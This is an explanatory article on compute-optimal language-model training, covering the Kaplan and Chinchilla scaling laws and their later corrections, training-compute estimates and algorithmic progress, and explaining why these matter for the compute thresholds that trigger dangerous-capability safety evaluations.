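# Compute-optimal training, the timing of dangerous AI capabilities, and compute thresholds for safety evaluation

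## Training compute, loss and safety evaluation

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data in the way that produces the strongest model. The idea comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters for AI safety because better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation, so abilities that could do serious harm may appear sooner than one would predict from hardware growth alone. It also matters because several governments decide which models need extra scrutiny based on the amount of computation used to train them.

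### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed series of calculations. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At every position, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

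Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with chip speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

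A developer can also estimate training compute without looking at the hardware at all. The usual rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Researchers call this the forward pass. In the backward pass the program works out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

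training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6ND rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the guidelines of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data. Multiplying 6 by 3.8 × 10⁹ and by 3.3 × 10¹² gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure in the guidelines. This would take about 400 A100s a week at full speed, but chips run well below their rated speed in practice, so the job would take longer.

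A second example in the guidelines has only 1 billion parameters, but its developer trained it for 370,000 chip-hours on the newer H100. That comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly nine times as much compute as in the first example, for a model about a quarter of the size. A small model can therefore be trained with a large amount of compute.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and his co-authors dropped this term because it was small for the models they studied. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on how to study the effects of scale, keeps the factor of 6 but includes that term. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That limit is more than a thousand times the compute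 of the 3.8-billion-parameter example.

### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes it as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because the better a computer can predict what comes next in a text, the less space it needs to store that text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in AI development as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

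Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30, and at a probability of one, it is zero. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text that the developer kept out of training. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

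Researchers like to measure loss because it changes so regularly. Kaplan and his co-authors trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. On their figures, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent if the developer chooses the model's size well. (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla model, later corrected their account of how to choose it, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.) So a small drop in loss can reflect a very large increase in compute or a substantial improvement in method.

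A loss figure means little unless we know what text the model was predicting and how that text was split into tokens. Some text is easier to predict, and developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, which by itself lowers Anthropic's loss per token.

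### Reinforcement learning and inference

After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further in several stages, together called post-training. They usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

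*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to study how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible play, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never produced before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. The researchers found the same link between pretraining and later performance in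 a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

Reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model's capabilities in ways that are not reflected in its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

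Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the 3.8-billion-parameter model above needs about 7.6 billion FLOP for each token. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, and the model would have to write roughly a billion such answers to match the compute used in its training. Any single user needs very little compute by comparison, and can often get a better answer by letting the model reason for longer.

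### What a count of training compute includes

Every count of training compute includes pretraining, but practice varies on what else to include. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining. They argued that the established scaling curves relate performance to pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to that compute. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14 percent. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone fine-tuned an existing model.

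The more common method is to add pretraining and post-training compute together. The research organization Epoch AI does this in its estimates, and California's law on frontier AI requires it, counting the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (statute text published by Counsel Stack). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the law the same way. For a long time the choice of method hardly affected the total. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. According to the same article, compute for reasoning-focused post-training is growing much faster than pretraining compute and could soon exceed it.

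The usual total for training compute leaves out some computation that helps shape the model. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total normally excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Totals also normally exclude the compute for reward models, the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. Methods differ on synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act suggests including the compute that produced it, while Epoch AI leaves that compute out of its estimates. None of these totals include inference compute at the point of use, or reflect the gains a model gets from tools such as web search or a coding environment, which need no further training.

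### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable catastrophic harm. The standard examples are serious help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability or is close to having it. For instance, testers may ask the model expert questions about pathogens or have it try to break into a practice computer network. These evaluations measure what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. Finding out whether the model would do harm of its own accord requires different tests.

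A tester who tries a model briefly and without tools may miss an ability that a determined user would find. Heim and Koessler therefore say that a thorough evaluation should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible. They recommend that developers repeat the evaluation from time to time, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, but not for every minor variant.

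In the scheme that Heim and Koessler propose, training compute determines only whether a model is evaluated closely. Evaluators then compare the model's abilities with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for particular protections. A model that reaches one might need stronger security against the theft of its parameters, or restrictions on who may use it, and its developer might have to postpone release. If the results are reassuring, the developer may drop precautions it took before they were known.

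Evaluation can also determine whether training continues. Pachocki proposes that leading developers agree on how to evaluate new models by the time anyone first uses them. He also wants the developers to commit to limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a specific milestone.

### The argument in five premises

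The argument for using compute to trigger safety review has five premises, the last of which is also its recommendation.

1. Better training methods raise the capability that a developer gets from each unit of compute, sometimes abruptly. A recent example of an abrupt change comes from Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. These are rates per year, so larger training runs may account for part of the change.

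2. Dangerous capabilities can therefore arrive earlier than expected. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss continues to fall, does not know what they will be, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today", in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes.

3. Evaluation takes time and can fall behind. Testers have to design the tests, draw out what the model can do and interpret the results, while developers go on training.

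4. Compute is known before a model exists. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it from the planned architecture and amount of data, and has good reason to do so carefully: they put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million.

5. Compute should therefore trigger review, so that a training run above a set size brings evaluation with it. Some laws already contain such lines, at 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, summarizes them.

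The worry depends on Premise 1, because without better methods, a forecast based on hardware would give adequate warning of dangerous capabilities. But the same premise also makes compute a weaker guide to capability, since each improvement in method lets a developer build an equally dangerous model with compute further below the rule's threshold.

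## How compute-optimal training gets more from the same compute

Under the 6ND rule, a developer can use the same amount of compute for different combinations of model size and training data. For example, 6 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text, or one with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. These two models will not have the same loss. A model that is too small cannot capture all the patterns in its training text, while one that is too large for its data is not trained on enough text to make use of its size. The split with the lowest loss is somewhere in between. From 2020 to 2022, researchers revised their estimate of this split, which let developers get considerably more from the same hardware.

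### The advice to build bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer. They found that large models learn more from each token than small ones, so they reach a given loss with less text. They concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a very large model and stop well before the loss stops falling. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data.

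The large models of the next two years followed this pattern. Parameter counts rose past 500 billion while training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens or less. The figures below come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced Chinchilla, the last model in the list.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
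| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had already identified a problem with their recipe in the 2020 paper. It increased the data so slowly that, at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the predicted loss would fall below what that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their trends must break down there or earlier. Gopher's training compute was within a factor of two of that estimate.

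### Three ways of finding the optimum

For the Chinchilla paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

In the first method, the researchers trained each model size four times, on schedules that differed in length by up to a factor of 16, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had trained on. Both grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.50.

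For the second method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets in advance, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, using fewer tokens for larger models. The final losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. This gave an exponent of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

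The third method fits one formula to all the final losses at once. It gave 0.46 and 0.54.

On any of these estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both the model's size and the amount of training data. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives it. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared their recipe directly with the 2020 one at 10²¹ FLOP. Under the 2020 recipe, the model should have 4.7 billion parameters, and under theirs, 2.9 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss. When they repeated the second method on two other bodies of text, the exponent for parameters was 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code, so the result does not seem to depend much on the kind of text.

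### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only when the rate has come down by the end. Kaplan's team used one long schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured losses partway through. Because the rate had not yet come down, those losses were too high and made short runs look worse than they were. The 2026 survey gives a similar explanation, tracing the error to losses measured early in training.

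It is probably wrong, or at best a small part of the explanation. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of the paper's two datasets, the exponent for parameters was 0.84 before the corrections, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each step).

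- Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each possible token. Including it brought the exponent down to 0.71. The omission makes little difference in a large model but hides most of the compute in a very small one.
- Training normally starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up was the same length for every model, and small models needed extra tokens just to get past it. A shorter warm-up for smaller models gave 0.60.
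- Matching the decay of the learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann's explanation would suggest, moved the exponent only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, and this last experiment used no decay at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two results to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The count excluded the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token as it enters the model. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to the model sizes Kaplan's team had studied, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

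Porian's team and Pearce and Song divide the error among its causes differently, partly because Porian's team tried to reproduce the unadjusted exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song tried to reproduce the adjusted 0.73. Both groups attribute much of the error to small models, in which the parts that Kaplan's team left out make up a large share of the whole. They also agree that the correct exponent is close to one half.

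### The loss formula and its optimum

The formula behind the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

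To find the best split for a given amount of compute C:

1. The budget ties the two quantities together. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N).
2. Putting this into the formula gives L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β. As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises.
3. At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to N is zero: −αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.
4. Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
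5. Solving for each quantity in terms of compute gives N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The left side of step 4 measures how much the loss falls for each 1 percent added to the parameters, and the right side measures the same for the tokens. The two sides are equal at the optimum. If the right side is larger, the developer would do better with a smaller model and more data.

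Step 5 shows why model size and the amount of training data should grow at similar rates. Both exponents would be exactly one half if α and β were equal, and the fitted values of α and β are fairly close.

The same algebra implies that loss falls slowly as compute grows. When a developer always chooses the best split, the excess loss (the part above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). Pearce and Song give this exponent as −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and halving it takes almost 50 times the compute.

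### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind published its Gopher results in 2021, the year before the Chinchilla paper. By the 6ND rule, training Gopher took 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. They treat the two budgets as equal, although by this rule Chinchilla's was 17 percent larger.

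The formula gives these losses:

| | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra data lowers it by 0.088. Gopher had far too little data for its size. By the condition in step 4, adding 1 percent to its data would have reduced its loss about four times as much as adding 1 percent to its parameters. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget explains only about a tenth of the difference in loss.

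Even a 0.06 gap in loss made a clear difference on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On average, 73 forecasters predicted that the best model would score 63.4 percent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also cost a quarter as much to run as Gopher.

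The comparison is an imperfect test of how to divide compute because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and data mix, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the newer optimizer and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Chinchilla and Gopher are also the only two comparable runs at that scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge.

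The formula avoids these complications, and it gives the least compute that would have matched Gopher's loss. That loss exceeds E by 0.303. Step 4 shows that, at the optimum, the size penalty accounts for 0.137 of this and the data penalty for 0.166. Setting 406.4/N^0.34 equal to 0.137 gives a model with about 16 billion parameters, and setting 410.7/D^0.28 equal to 0.166 gives about 1.3 trillion tokens. Training that model takes 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of what Gopher used. On the published coefficients, then, dividing the compute better had the same effect as a fourfold increase in hardware.

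### A replication that halves the saving

That figure depends on coefficients that turned out to be wrong. The optimal run just described uses about 80 tokens per parameter, four times as many as Chinchilla had. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) calculated that the published formula gives an optimum of roughly 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the first two methods give 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

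DeepMind had not released its data, so "Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and the dot's color gave the model's loss. The replication dropped five outliers and refitted DeepMind's formula to the remaining 240 points.

The replicators found two mistakes. First, the original paper rounded its estimate of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the formula raises the size of the dataset to that power, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them up. This made the errors look so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The second mistake also explains why the original margins of error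 were so narrow. The replicators estimate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The lower half of this table repeats the Gopher calculation with each set of coefficients.

| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
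| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Gopher's loss | 1.993 | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Best model that matches Gopher | 16 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 23 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 47 billion parameters, 0.9 trillion tokens |
| Compute needed, as a share of Gopher's | 25% | 32% | 50% |

The refit supports the 2022 paper's main conclusion but casts doubt on its formula. With the new coefficients, the exponent for parameters is 0.51, and the best model for DeepMind's estimate of Gopher's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. But the estimated reduction in compute shrinks from fourfold to twofold. Twofold is the better estimate because the refitted formula fits the data. It still means that a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with half the hardware, and therefore sooner than hardware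 growth alone would have allowed.

The saving from switching from Kaplan's recipe to the Chinchilla recipe varies with scale, however, because Kaplan's recipe increases model size too fast. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio of its model size to the Chinchilla model size grows by a factor of 1.7. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the saving as a function of compute. The paper calculates it much as above, by dividing the compute actually used by the compute an optimal run would need for the same loss.

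The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is also uncertain at the scale of today's largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. They also cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality data lowers the best ratio.

Small mistakes waste only a small share of the compute. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the valley-fitting method, which Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all used. The valleys are not true parabolas, so the fitted low point is slightly off unless α and β are equal, and poorly centered experiments make this worse. Using the data that Meta published for Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, they found that the method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. That error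 wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute, because the valley is shallow near the bottom. Gopher was much further from the low point. Still, 6.5 percent of Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a large amount, nearly five times the compute used to train Gopher.

### Training past the optimum

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a developer with many users may prefer a smaller model and make up for its size by training it on more data. Researchers call this overtraining.

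The refitted formula shows what the trade looks like. These three models would all have Chinchilla's loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the model adds about 30 percent to the training compute. The smaller model saves that much compute in use once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, counting both input and output. Halving it again adds much more training compute, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of data would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, since the size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire excess loss. These figures are rough, because all three runs are longer than any in the data behind the formula.

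Using the original coefficients, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could make the same trade by using about 16 times as much training compute to cut the compute per use by a factor of about 5. If a model is already compute-optimal, a developer cannot reduce its training compute by making it larger, because a larger model with the same loss needs more compute for both training and use. Other techniques, such as letting a model reason for longer, do allow a developer to use less compute in training and more at the time of use.

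Overtraining is now standard for smaller models. The 3.8-billion-parameter example in the European Commission's guidelines is trained on almost 870 tokens per parameter, over 40 times the rule of thumb. According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually plan to overtrain small and medium-sized models, while the largest model in a family is often still close to the optimum. An overtrained model uses more compute than it needed to reach its loss, so its training compute makes it look more capable than it is.

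### When data runs short

The Chinchilla recipe calls for 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about 58 trillion. The formula assumes that the model sees every token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again, but each further pass, or epoch, teaches the model less than the one before.

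*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that training for about four passes over the same data works almost as well as training on the same amount of fresh text. Worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes and had stopped by 40. If four passes are nearly as good as new text, a 10²⁷ FLOP run could need only around 15 trillion different tokens.

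Repetition also changes the developer's problem. In the original version, the numbers of parameters and tokens determine the compute. When text is limited, compute can keep growing after the new text runs out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the extreme case of a fixed body of text and unlimited compute. The developer can then make more passes over the text, enlarge the model or change the regularization (the measures that keep a model from simply memorizing its training text).

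*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured how the loss of a fixed-size model depends separately on compute and on the amount of fresh data. When data was scarce, a modest amount of compute beyond the first pass lowered the loss substantially. It was best to use extra compute for repeated passes first, and later to increase data and compute together. A developer who is short of text and stops after one pass therefore misses an easy improvement.

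### Mixture-of-experts models

The models discussed so far use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Compute depends on the number of parameters active for each token, which is much smaller than the total. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes the common estimate, which is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token plus the compute for attention, which relates tokens to one another.

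A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. An ordinary, or dense, model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 times as much.

This design lowers the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity to the Chinchilla formula. Sparsity is higher when a smaller share of the model is active. As sparsity rose, the best total number of parameters went up and the best number of active parameters went down. The achievable loss also fell at all five compute budgets the researchers compared.

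Researchers disagree about how much of the Chinchilla recipe applies to mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent consider the laws for dense models inapplicable. They fit a new law with five factors, including the number of active experts, and find that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the model grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) still recommends increasing data and active parameters together, and finds that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the formula rather than the exponents. The two positions are partly compatible. Growing model and data together seems to carry over, but the figure of 20 tokens per parameter does not, since it comes from dense models and it is unclear which count of parameters it should apply to.

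### Dividing compute with reinforcement learning

When training includes a large reinforcement learning stage, developers also have to decide how to divide compute between that stage and pretraining. Shen and colleagues tested different divisions in chess experiments. For a given model size and total compute budget, they took copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, spent the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, and checked which division produced the model that solved the most puzzles.

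With a small compute budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards good attempts, and a weak model makes too few of them to learn much. As the budget grows, further pretraining helps less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For a 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5 percent to 32 percent.

The answer also depends on how people will use the model. Those shares are for puzzles solved at the first attempt. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

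The older result held up within pretraining, since the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss at each budget was also close to the best split for solving puzzles. However, the study used very small models. Its largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so 32 percent can't be taken as the right share for a leading developer. The upward trend is more informative, and it is consistent with the rapid growth of reinforcement learning compute at the largest developers.

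## Effective compute and the timing of dangerous capabilities

The Chinchilla recipe is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Other examples include better network designs, better optimizers and better-chosen training text. How much sooner such improvements bring a dangerous capability depends on their size and on how fast other drivers of capability are growing.

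### Methods, hardware and spending

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. Suppose a developer in 2026 needs a third of the compute that 2025 methods would have needed for the same result. A 2026 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to 2025, because 2025 methods would have needed that much compute to produce an equally good model.

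Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to performance into two steps. Chips turn a budget of i dollars into compute, b = f_h(i), and training methods turn that compute into performance, p = f_a(b). Together these give

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware progress improves f_h, so each dollar buys more operations. Algorithmic progress improves f_a, so each operation yields more performance. Higher spending raises i without changing either function.

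Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest language models is growing 5× a year, their training cost 3.5×, and chip performance per dollar 1.49×. The last two rates multiply to 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute, so on a logarithmic scale about three quarters of that growth comes from developers spending more. Better methods further multiply effective compute.

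Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training their largest models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

### Estimating the yearly gain

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text samples and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula with effective parameters and effective data in place of the real ones:

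N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which new methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If new methods doubled both effective parameters and effective data every 16.8 months, they would double effective compute every 8.4 months.

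Ho and his co-authors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and plausibly by anything from 1.8 to 6.3. By extrapolation, better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. Ho and his co-authors warned that they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

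The estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Updated data also widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

Newer estimates from published models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a single capability scale and measures how the compute needed for a given score falls over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach a given capability level. The resulting estimate depends heavily on how the trends at different levels are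 averaged.

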